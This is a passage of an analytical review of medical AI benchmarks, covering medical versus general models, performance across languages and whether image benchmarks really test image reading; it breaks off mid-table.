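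BRIDGE shows the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2 without worked examples, compared with 29.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general model of the same size and generation. At 70 billion parameters, the scores were 33.4 and 39.1. The best medical model, Baichuan-M1-14B, scored 36.1, the same as Phi-4, a general model of equal size. Wu and colleagues later compared 95 models and still found that medical models built on older architectures often did worse than newer general ones.

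### Why medical training can lower a score

Much of the gap between medical and general models comes from general models improving quickly. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical tuning raised the scores of two models by about 17% and 20% over their base models, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average. A medical model can therefore outperform the older model it was built on and still score below a newer general model. This can't explain the gap between the 8B pair in BRIDGE, however, because both models belong to the Llama 3.1 generation.

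Wu and colleagues also blame narrow tuning. Developers mostly train medical models on textbooks and papers, and often on only a few kinds of task, such as multiple choice. OpenBioLLM 70B fits this explanation, since it answers journal cases well but codes diagnoses poorly. Dorfner and colleagues suspect *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during further training. They suggest that tuning on questions and answers does less damage than further training on medical text, because the models tuned only on questions and answers lost less. But OpenBioLLM 8B, which was tuned only that way, lost 34 to 39 points on the journal cases, while BioMistral, which was further trained on papers, lost 9 to 24.

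Some models also lost the ability to answer in a usable form. PMC-Llama 7B got 2.3% of the NEJM cases right and Meditron 7B got 4.9%. Random choice among the five options would give 20%, so lack of knowledge can't explain scores this low. Both models produced unintelligible output until the researchers moved the case to the end of the prompt, and many of their answers probably remained unusable. Unusable answers also lose marks in BRIDGE.

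Five worked examples raised OpenBioLLM 8B's score on BRIDGE from 14.0 to 33.1 and Meditron 70B's from 15.7 to 32.1. Five examples can't teach a model that much medicine, so the gains fit the idea that these models had the knowledge but answered in the wrong format. But examples also convey a dataset's labelling conventions, and general models gained from them too. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 12.7 to 24.4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained about as much. The two medical models gained 16 to 19 points, so perhaps only the last few points come from repairing damage done by medical training. Counting the invalid answers separately would settle this.

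Developers can try to prevent the damage by merging the trained model with the original. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen chat models on German medical web pages and merged each one with its original by spherical interpolation,

*w = [sin((1 − t)θ) · w₀ + sin(tθ) · w₁] / sin θ*,

where *w₀* and *w₁* are the original and the newly trained weights, *θ* is the angle between them, and *t* sets the share of the new weights. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, soon preferred the merged models' answers. This preference reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens of training, while accuracy on exam questions took 3.5 billion. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, but factual accuracy kept improving until the end.

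A model can therefore start to sound more medical before its medical knowledge improves, though with only six models, the difference in speed is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). On 180 German HealthBench items, which are scored more strictly using doctors' criteria, only two of the eight models finished with a higher score than they started with. Merging may have preserved the models' ability to follow instructions, but it didn't make the medical training reliably useful.

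### Why small trained models still gain from notes

Jiang and colleagues trained Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU's health records and 627 billion tokens of web text. Throughout this training, its scores for predicting readmission, length of stay and refused insurance claims stayed near or below chance, even as its reading of PubMedQA abstracts improved. After fine-tuning on labelled notes, the one-billion-parameter version beat similarly tuned general models on all five of the study's tasks, by 0.04 to 0.07 in AUC. One of those models was 70 times larger, though the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights in it.

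The early training helped Lang1 make better use of labelled notes, and its lead over general models of similar size was largest when those notes were scarce. Even with all 362,259 labelled notes, its AUC for readmission was 0.07 higher than that of the same network without any earlier training. The benefit extended beyond NYU's style of writing, since Lang1 scored 0.66 in Boston and Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.61 after both were trained on the task at NYU.

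A small model like BERT has been trained on little medical text, so it can learn from clinical notes that "HFrEF" and "Lasix" are related before it is trained on any labels. It also has no general ability to follow instructions that further training could damage, because its answer comes from a layer trained for one task. A large general model has already been trained on much of the medical literature on the web, as Dorfner and colleagues point out, so more papers may mostly repeat what it has learned. The results on the overdose records fit this account. BioClinicalBERT did far better than plain BERT on the later records, but Qwen 3 1.7B, a larger general model with no special clinical training, did just as well.

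Training on labelled examples can help more than training on medical text. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, a general model, found facts such as housing problems in notes better than prompted ChatGPT models did, except for GPT-4 with ten examples. In the NYU study, fine-tuning gave the smallest gain over the best prompted model in predicting death in hospital, where the AUC was already 0.94 and rose by 0.02. The largest gain in AUC, 0.24, was in predicting which claims insurers would refuse, which depends on the insurers' rules as well as on medicine.

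Training on hospital notes might still improve large models, because privacy rules keep most of these notes out of general training text (*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, 2026). The poor results of medical chat models don't rule this out, since most of them were trained on papers and exam questions. A fair test would train two copies of a current large model, one on notes and one on papers, and compare both with the original at a hospital whose data wasn't used to train either copy.

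## Performance in languages other than English

Most of the scores so far come from English text. A hospital that keeps its records in another language has to judge whether they apply to that language too. Researchers can test this with a translated English exam, the country's own exam, or notes that staff wrote in the language. These tests measure different things, but people often cite their results as if they were interchangeable.

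### Translated exams, national exams and local notes

| Test | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| English exam in translation | Questions and right answers | Language, plus any errors or unnatural wording from the translation |
| The country's own exam | Roughly, the type of task | Language, questions, difficulty, guidelines, drugs and common diseases |
| Notes written in the language | Nothing, unless researchers match the tasks | All of the above, plus abbreviations, note style and labelling rules |

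A translated exam keeps the medical assumptions of the country it came from, so if a model does worse on it than on the original, the cause must be the language or the translation. For the same reason, a model could do well on the exam and still give poor advice where the language is spoken. A US question about a child with fever, translated into Swahili for use in Kenya, still has an answer key that assumes malaria is rare.

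A national exam covers the right guidelines, drugs and diseases for its country, but its questions may be easier or harder than the American ones. The Chinese questions in MedQA are not translations of the English questions, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of language. Accuracy can also fall when the country changes but the language doesn't. AfriMed-QA has about 15,000 questions from medical schools in 16 African countries, all in English, so language can't explain why models did worse on its multiple-choice questions than on MedQA. The models tested on Pakistani hospital notes also lost accuracy without a change of language.

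Notes written in the language are closest to what a hospital needs, but a low score on them is the hardest to explain.

### How a language can lower a score

The most obvious cause is a lack of training text. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that English sources made up over 92% of the training text of the 2020 model GPT-3. Medical text is scarcer still in languages such as Yoruba. More training in the language helps. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on medical questions in 12 languages, its average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 62.2%, with substantial gains in the African languages. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the format, because the training and test questions came from the same collections.

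Tokenizers are another likely cause. They usually have whole-word tokens for common English words but split words in less common languages into many short pieces. The same piece may occur in many unrelated words, so the model has to infer the meaning from the combination. Using more tokens also means that less text fits in the model's input. If a note needs 1,000 tokens in English and 2,500 in another language, a model that can process 8,000 tokens at once has room for eight notes in English but only three in the other language.

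Local abbreviations are a problem even in languages with plenty of training text. In German notes, "HWI" can mean a urinary tract infection (*Harnwegsinfekt*) or a heart attack of the posterior wall (*Hinterwandinfarkt*). Doctors in many countries also mix English terms into their notes. A Thai clinician who worked on *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with the same 1,000 items in nine languages, explained that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so doctors keep the English word, which they find clearer than a Thai spelling of it. The vocabulary of an exam translated entirely into Thai may therefore be harder for a model than that of a real Thai note.

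The language of the instructions may also affect performance. In BRIDGE, Wu and colleagues kept a task's original instructions if they were in the language of the text, but wrote the rest of the prompt in English. Yang and colleagues wrote the whole prompt in the language of the test, arguing that mixed prompts could distort the result. Mixed prompts are also defensible, since a hospital in Oslo might well use English instructions with Norwegian notes. Neither group reports what happens when only the language of the instructions changes, so the size of this effect is unclear.

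Some models reason in English even when the question is in another language. *HealMed* examined 15 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model that often writes out its reasoning. All 15 Chinese answers showed reasoning in Chinese. Seven of the Thai answers showed reasoning, all mainly in English. When it reasons in English, the model has to understand the Thai question and translate its conclusion correctly, as well as get the medicine right, although this isn't necessarily a weakness.

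### BRIDGE by language

BRIDGE is the broadest comparison on clinical text, with nine languages. Mass General Brigham presents it as a way to find gaps in performance that affect patients who don't speak English. Its scores from prompts without worked examples don't show that models get steadily worse outside English, though people sometimes cite BRIDGE as proof that they do.

| Language | Tasks | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
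|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 3 | 72.2 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Russian | 4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| Norwegian | 3 | 54.1 | 21.5 | 13.8 |
| German | 4 | 52.2 | 21.2 | 9.1 |
| French | 3 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 19.8 |
| English | 35 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 26.1 |
| Chinese | 16 | 43.9 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| Japanese | 5 | 37.4 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| Spanish | 14 | 25.4 | 14.3 | 8.4 |

GPT-4o scored higher in five languages than in English, but each language has different tasks, so the scores don't show that it performs better on Portuguese text than on English text.

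An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model scores 90 on classification and 30 on coding in English, and 95 and 35 in another language, so that it is better at both tasks in the other language. The English part of the benchmark has four classification tasks and one coding task, and the other part has one classification task and four coding tasks. The averages are

*English: (4 · 90 + 30) / 5 = 78*, and *other language: (95 + 4 · 35) / 5 = 47*.

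The other language seems to be 31 points worse, although the model does better in it on every kind of task.

A difference in tasks probably explains the low Spanish score. Seven of the 14 Spanish tasks ask for codes from a medical catalogue, a type of task on which no model reached 10 points without being shown examples. The English tasks include no obvious equivalent. Where the tasks are similar, the result is different. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at finding names, dates and other identifying details in Spanish than in English.

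The Portuguese score, by contrast, is misleadingly high. Two of the three tasks are to predict hospitalisation and death from Brazilian hospital records, and a model may score well on these with little reading comprehension, as it may when predicting deaths in MIMIC-III. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a tiny model, came within four points of GPT-4o in Portuguese but was 43 points behind it in German. The three Norwegian tasks use synthetic text, which may be tidier than real notes.

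Whether GPT-4o scores higher in English or in other languages overall depends on how the scores are averaged. Its average over the 52 tasks in other languages is about 43.0, four points below its English average. Weighting the eight other languages equally gives 49.8, which is above the English average. Leaving out Spanish raises the average over tasks to 49.5, so the apparent loss outside English comes entirely from the Spanish tasks.

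Comparing models within a language is safer, because they all face the same tasks. Llama 3.1 8B reached 73% of GPT-4o's score in English but only 40% in Norwegian. The Norwegian result is about what one would expect from the type of task alone, so the drop doesn't show that small models lose more outside English. All three Norwegian tasks are extraction tasks, which small models do badly in any language. Over all nine languages, Llama's score was 50% of GPT-4o's for extracting entities and 34% for extracting events.

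Wu and colleagues write that many advanced models adapt well across languages, but that medical models trained mainly in English do comparatively badly in other languages. They don't report a steady loss outside English either, and a talk summary from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, mentions only wide variation between languages. BRIDGE can help a hospital choose a model for Spanish coding or German extraction, but it can't show how much a model loses by moving from English to either language.

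### The same questions in nine languages

*HealMed* is much better suited to that question. Its items come from nine English-language versions of existing datasets, including MedQA. Language models translated them into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. About 600 of the items have fixed answers. These are multiple-choice questions and questions about whether one statement follows from another, and fourteen models answered them.

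| Language | Average loss against English, in points |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The models did worse in every other language tested than in English, but the size of the drop varied widely. Thai counts as a lower-resource language in the study, along with Swahili and Zulu, yet the models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese and Chinese.

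The averages also hide large differences between models. The five proprietary models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) scored on average only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the three lower-resource languages than in the other six. They averaged 79% to 84% accuracy in those three languages, while none of the nine open models averaged above 60%. Nine of the 14 models, presumably the open ones, lost at least 20 points in Zulu.

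The choice of language can also reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B had nearly the same average over all nine languages, 65.0% and 65.3%, but the gap between the six higher-resource languages and the other three was 26.8 points for Qwen and 9.7 for Gemma. From these figures, we can calculate that Qwen averaged about 73.9% in the higher-resource languages and Gemma 68.5%, while in the other three Qwen averaged about 47.1% and Gemma 58.8%.

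| Model | Six higher-resource languages | Thai, Swahili and Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.9% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.5% | 58.8% |

The overall average wouldn't help a hospital choose a model. On these figures, a hospital in Germany would probably prefer Qwen, and one in South Africa that works in Zulu would prefer Gemma.

Medical training did not remove the gap. The three medical models in *HealMed* scored 14 to 21 points lower in the lower-resource languages. In Yang and colleagues' larger comparison, the medical model MedGemma outperformed its general base model in all 12 languages, but several other medical models did worse than their general counterparts, some by more than 20 points.

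### Open answers and the judge's own language problem

Ten of the models also answered 400 open questions in each language. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, using a reference answer that experts had checked. Compared with English, the average grade was 0.09 to 0.27 lower in the five other higher-resource languages, 0.36 lower in Thai, 0.94 lower in Swahili and 1.26 lower in Zulu. GPT-5.4 showed no loss in the lower-resource languages, scoring 4.35 there and 4.31 in the higher-resource ones.

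The smaller losses may come from the judge's grading. Medical experts graded 45 of the same answers in each of Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The judge's average score nearly matched theirs in Thai, but was 0.44 lower in Chinese and 0.76 lower in Japanese. Both differences are larger than any loss the judge found in the higher-resource languages. Without a similar check in English, it is unclear whether the judge grades Japanese especially harshly or is harsh in every language except Thai.

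The experts did not check the judge in Swahili or Zulu, where the losses were largest. Still, a loss of more than a point is unlikely to be due entirely to errors by the judge, since the models also did badly on the questions with fixed answers. The judge found problems with medical terms in 64% of the Zulu answers, and the wrong language or a mixture of languages in 31%. A multiple-choice test would miss these problems, because the model only has to pick a letter.

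### How much of the loss comes from translation?

Poor translation can't explain most of the drop in Zulu scores, though it could make a model look worse than it is. The proprietary models did well on the same text, which they could not have done if the translation had destroyed the meaning of many questions.

However, the text may be easier for models than the Zulu a nurse or doctor would write. Claude models translated it from English, and the experts changed only 1.1% of the words. Text written by one language model may be easier for other models than text written by a person. A close translation also keeps much of the English sentence structure, which could help a model that reasons in English.

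*HealMed* compares scores on the corrected text with scores on the original machine translation. The scores differed by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, regardless of direction. The paper concludes that people using benchmarks that rely on machine translation alone may mistake translation errors for limits of the models.

That may be right, but these figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Each of the six datasets has only about 100 questions per language, and the average ignores whether scores rose or fell, so random variation alone would put it above zero. If a model's result changes at random on 20 of 100 questions, from right to wrong or the reverse, its score moves by 3.5 points on average, even if the text is no easier or harder. The scores also changed more in Zulu, where the experts changed only 1.1% of the words, than in German, where they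 changed 12.1% (including formatting corrections). Changes that go in the same direction for most models are better evidence. For instance, correcting the Chinese version of MedNLI, a set of questions based on sentences from clinical notes, raised the average score of the 14 models by 3.4 points.

Datasets first written in a language other than English can also help show whether translation affects performance. Yang and colleagues tested 56 models in 12 languages, using some datasets originally in English and others originally in Spanish. On the English datasets, models did significantly worse in most other languages than in English. On the Spanish datasets, the differences between Spanish and the other higher-resource languages were notably smaller. Models may therefore usually do better in English partly because the English questions are the originals and the others are translations. The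 evidence is indirect, because the two groups of datasets also differ in subject and difficulty. In Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, nearly all models did much worse, whichever language the questions were first written in.

Yang and colleagues' translations may also vary in quality. Their translation system could look up medical terms in a dictionary of about 350,000 pairs for the better-resourced languages, but the dictionary did not cover the four African languages. Doctors checked only samples of the translations.

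### CardioLM in seven languages

*CardioLM* similarly tests extraction. Danu and colleagues took 508 cardiology case reports in Spanish, machine-translated them into six other languages, transferred the labels and had clinicians review the result. They trained small models to mark diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs, including some trained on a single language and a joint model trained on all seven. They kept all versions of a case together in either the training or the test data, so the joint model couldn't learn a test case from its translation.

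The table gives F1 scores for models that mark all four types. The last column also counts answers that only partly overlap with the correct text.

| Language | Best single-language model | Joint model | Joint model, partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Czech | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| English | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Swedish | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
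| Italian | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Romanian | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The joint model did as well in Czech as in English, and the best result was in Spanish, the only language in which the text was original. This fits the results from Yang and colleagues' Spanish datasets. Labels that shifted slightly in translation explain little of the Spanish lead, because it is almost as large when partial overlaps count.

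The joint model's results suggest that a hospital with few labelled notes in its own language could benefit from labelled text in other languages. But the joint model was larger than the single-language models, which may explain some of its lead. Translations of the same cases also share their content, so they are probably more useful as extra training data than unrelated notes from another country.

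Drug names were the easiest to find in every language. The joint model scored 0.86 to 0.89 for drugs but only 0.61 to 0.70 for symptoms. Drug names are more standardised, while patients and doctors can describe a symptom in many ways. A hospital that gets good results for drugs in its language may not get them for symptoms.

These are case reports, not clinical notes, and six of the seven versions are translations. Danu and colleagues also had one clinician per language rate the output on synthetic hospital records and real discharge letters. The clinicians gave the new models an average of 73%, compared with 26% for an older system based on rules and dictionaries. The letters were also machine translations, from Greek, so the ratings don't show how the models perform on notes with the abbreviations and writing habits of, say, a Czech ward.

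### Notes written in the language

There is less evidence from real notes. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Menezes and colleagues used GPT-4 to answer 14 questions about each of 56 notes from hospitals in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Italy. Two physicians judged every answer. Both agreed with GPT-4 on 88% of the answers about Spanish notes, 84% for Italian and 77% for English.

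There was no sign of a loss outside English, but only seven of the notes were in Spanish and seven in Italian. The 14 answers about each note depend on the same text, so the 98 answers in each of these languages provide much less information than 98 independent answers would. The hospitals and physician judges also differed by language, so the Spanish notes may have been clearer or their judges more lenient. The result is little more than evidence against a very large loss in Spanish and Italian.

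DRAGON, a Dutch benchmark from 2025, is much larger, with 28 tasks and 28,824 medical reports from five Dutch care centres. Small models trained on four million Dutch clinical reports scored 0.770 on average, compared with 0.734 for models trained on general text. Those four million reports came from a sixth centre, so the benefit carried over to other Dutch hospitals. DRAGON is good evidence about which training helps with Dutch reports, but it has no matching English tasks, so it can't show whether Dutch is harder for a model than English.

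The error-detection study described earlier can't isolate the effect of language either, because its Japanese texts came from a different source.

A better test would use notes from a hospital where staff write in two languages, with the same labelling rules and the same doctors judging both. It would also help to translate real notes into English and ask a model the same questions about both versions. If the model did better on the translation, the original language would be a likely cause. But the translator might also have spelt out abbreviations or corrected errors, so the translation would have to keep the original abbreviations and errors.

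### Newer models and untested languages

The gap is now small for the strongest proprietary models on translated exam questions in German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese and Thai, and apparently even in Swahili and Zulu. Whether it has narrowed over time is harder to say, because *HealMed* compares different developers' models rather than successive versions of the same ones. Release date is clearly not the only factor. OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model Qwen3-32B both came out in April 2025, but the gap between the higher- and lower-resource languages was at most 5.5 points for o4-mini and 21.7 for Qwen3-32B when it reasoned before answering.

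Hospitals that run a small open model on their own machines therefore have the most reason to worry about performance in other languages. They can't rely on results from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8, even for the same questions. The open models in *HealMed* date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Yang and colleagues found that Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu remained difficult for all 56 models they tested, including GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4. *HealMed* suggests that Zulu is no longer difficult for the best models, but it doesn't include Wolof or Yoruba. Good results in Zulu are weak evidence about performance in the other two, because the three languages differ in how much training text exists and how tokenizers split their words.

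Some of the world's largest languages are also missing. *HealMed*, BRIDGE, *CardioLM* and Yang and colleagues' comparison give no scores for Hindi, Bengali, Urdu or Arabic, although Yang and colleagues have translated their questions into all four. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (2026) includes Arabic and Bulgarian, but its questions are about medical images. It keeps the image and the right answer the same in eight languages, so it can isolate the effect of the question's language, but it doesn't measure how well a model reads an Arabic note.

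The results above for Thai, Swahili and Zulu all come from translated questions. They show that some models can understand medical questions in these languages, but not whether the same models can follow a Thai progress note full of English abbreviations or a clinic record that switches between Zulu and English mid-sentence.

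## Do medical image benchmarks test the reading of images?

Many medical benchmarks pair each question with an X-ray, a photograph of a rash or a microscope slide, and developers cite the scores as evidence that a model can read medical images. These scores may fall in practice because hospital images differ from published ones in quality, equipment and patients. But if a model can reach the same score without the images, the benchmark hardly measures image reading. Researchers can check this with the *image-removal test*, in which they ask the same questions without the images and see how much of the score remains.

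### How text can give away the answer

Here is an invented question: "A tall, thin man of 22 has sudden chest pain and is short of breath. What does the chest X-ray show?" The options are left pneumothorax (air around the lung), right pneumothorax, left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and left rib fracture. The description alone suggests a pneumothorax, because the typical patient is a tall, thin young man.

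Even without the description, the options contain a clue. Three of the four are on the left and two are pneumothoraces, so "left pneumothorax" has the most in common with the others. Question writers can easily create this pattern, because changing one feature of the right option is a quick way to invent a wrong one. Some wrong options are also easy to rule out, such as a disease of old age in a question about a child.

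A model can also gain points without reading the image by giving the most common answer, just as a program that always answers yes gets 55% on PubMedQA. The test material may also have been in the model's training data, since many image questions come from public websites. For example, VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, uses cases from MedPix, a free online database.

Not all of these clues are flaws. Doctors use the patient's history too, so a question that can nearly be answered from the history can be a fair test of diagnosis, even though it is a poor test of image reading.

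### Scores with and without the images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two sets of multiple-choice cases published by the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026, but the accuracies below, in percent, come from the preprint.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
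|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

GPT-5 lost 13.3 points on the NEJM cases but only 3.7 on the JAMA cases. Most JAMA cases therefore seem answerable from the description alone, so a score of 87% on them is little evidence that a model can read an image. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the same study also judged JAMA mostly solvable from text, but they rated NEJM high on both visual and reasoning demands.

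Much of GPT-4o's loss of nearly 30 points on NEJM when the images were removed probably comes from refusals rather than heavier use of the images. GPT-4o often declined to answer without the image, and each refusal counted as an error. A large drop can therefore mean either that the model needs the image or that it sensibly declines to answer without it.

Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image. The text of such a question may be only "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing among five options would give 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 got 66 questions right instead of the 35 expected from guessing, far too many to be luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 33.7% and 37.7% without the images.

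The extra right answers seem to have come from the options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20.0%, exactly the guessing rate. Either a pattern among the original options, like the one in the invented question, or memorisation would explain this, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Memorisation would explain it because hundreds of questions ask only "What is the diagnosis?", so without the image a model could recognise one of them only by its options.

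In another variant, "Unknown" replaced one wrong option. "Unknown" was arguably the best answer without the image, yet GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini chose the original right answer 5 to 9 percentage points more often than before the replacement. Removing a wrong option would by itself add about 4 points, so the models can't have chosen "Unknown" very often.

The evidence from shuffling the options is weaker. GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, and Gu and colleagues infer that models partly rely on the position of the answer. But this is a difference of ten questions, and o4-mini's accuracy didn't change. With images, GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly after the shuffle, which the researchers say may be random variation.

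### The share of the score that remains

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The figures for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and those for the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

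This ratio counts lucky guesses as if they were knowledge. The correction for guessing is the same as for the exam questions earlier. If a model's accuracy is *s* and its chance of guessing right is *c*, it knows a share *k = (s − c) / (1 − c)* of the answers. If *t* is its accuracy without images, dividing the *k* without images by the *k* with them gives

*corrected ratio = (t − c) / (s − c)*.

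For GPT-5 on the 175 questions, the plain ratio is 37.7 / 66.3 = 0.57, and the corrected ratio is (37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20) = 0.38.

The correction matters most when questions have few answer options. The version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% on them with images and 50% without would have an uncorrected ratio of 0.67, although it had learned nothing from the text, and a corrected ratio of zero. The yes-or-no format may be one reason why the medical benchmarks had such high ratios.

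It also weakens another of the paper's findings, that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses already scores 50% without images, so adding them can raise its score by at most 50 points.

Both ratios for the other two medical benchmarks, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, can be calculated from counts the paper gives in another context. MicroVQA covers microscope images in biological research, and MedXpertQA-MM is the part of MedXpertQA that has images. Questions in both have five answer options.

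| Benchmark and model | With images, % | Without, % | Plain ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

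Contrary to the paper's general statement, adding the images raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on both benchmarks by more than it had scored without them. These counts may come from a separate run. Even so, corrected ratios of 0.25 to 0.64 are high for benchmarks meant to test image reading.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Without the images, GPT-5.1 scored higher on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and a general academic benchmark, MMMU-Pro, when given only the question than when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it treats the image as present. More cautious answers after the warning might also explain some of the difference. Either way, benchmark designers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

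### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a language model that cannot process images, on the 572,952 public training questions without the X-rays. The fine-tuned model beat all the leading image models in the comparison on the benchmark developers' private test set, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original Qwen model came out a year before ReXVQA, so its training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

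The result leaves little doubt that many of ReXVQA's answers can be predicted from its text. Language models now write many benchmark questions, and Asadi and colleagues list patterns in the wording of such questions among the possible clues to the answers.

The comparison with the radiologists was uneven, however, because none of them had studied half a million questions from the same source. The result still undermines any claim that outscoring radiologists on ReXVQA shows a model reads chest X-rays better than they do. It does not show that the leading image models used the same patterns. Those models scored lower and may have relied on the X-rays for much of what they got right.

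### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. All the models in a comparison first answer the benchmark's questions without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right, and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the deletion.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
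|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

The method works on any existing benchmark, and nobody has to work out how a question gives away its answer. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer, and these three models still got 45% to 50% right without images.

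But B-Clean also removes many sound questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions, so a benchmark with no clues in its text would lose about half its questions through luck. Testing each model several times, and deleting only the questions that it nearly always gets right, would keep many of these questions.

According to the published counts, GPT-5.1 answered 456 MicroVQA questions correctly without images and about 641 with them, so it got at least 185 right only when it had the image. B-Clean kept 240 questions, and GPT-5.1 answered only 37 of those correctly with images. The cleaning therefore removed at least 148 questions for which GPT-5.1 had apparently needed the image, because another model had answered them without it.

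The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% does not measure how inflated the original score was. Questions that are easy to answer from the text are often easy to answer from the image too, so removing them leaves a harder set overall. Asadi and colleagues accept that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

Cleaning the benchmarks barely changed how the models compared. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, but on the cleaned versions they were only about ten answers apart on the first and about five on the second.

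### Does a model use the image when it has one?

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it is there, just as a radiologist who suspects a pneumothorax from the history still looks at the X-ray. Suppose that 70 of 100 questions can be answered from the text alone and 80 from the image alone, with 60 counted in both groups. A model that uses both sources perfectly will score 90 with images and 70 without. Dividing the score without images by the score with them gives 0.78, even if the model examines every image.

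Gu and colleagues' own data show that the models used the images. When all the wrong options came from other questions, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the images and 90.9% with them. The questions and the number of options were the same, so the 71-point difference must come from the images. The four other models scored 68 to 82 points higher with the images than without them.

*Image substitution* is a more direct test. For 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and they conclude that it relied on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting the images.

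The same figures are also evidence that it did not ignore the images. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both versions of a question, and that answer can be right for only one of them, so its accuracies on the two versions can add up to at most 100%.

| Model | Original image, % | Substituted image, % | Sum |
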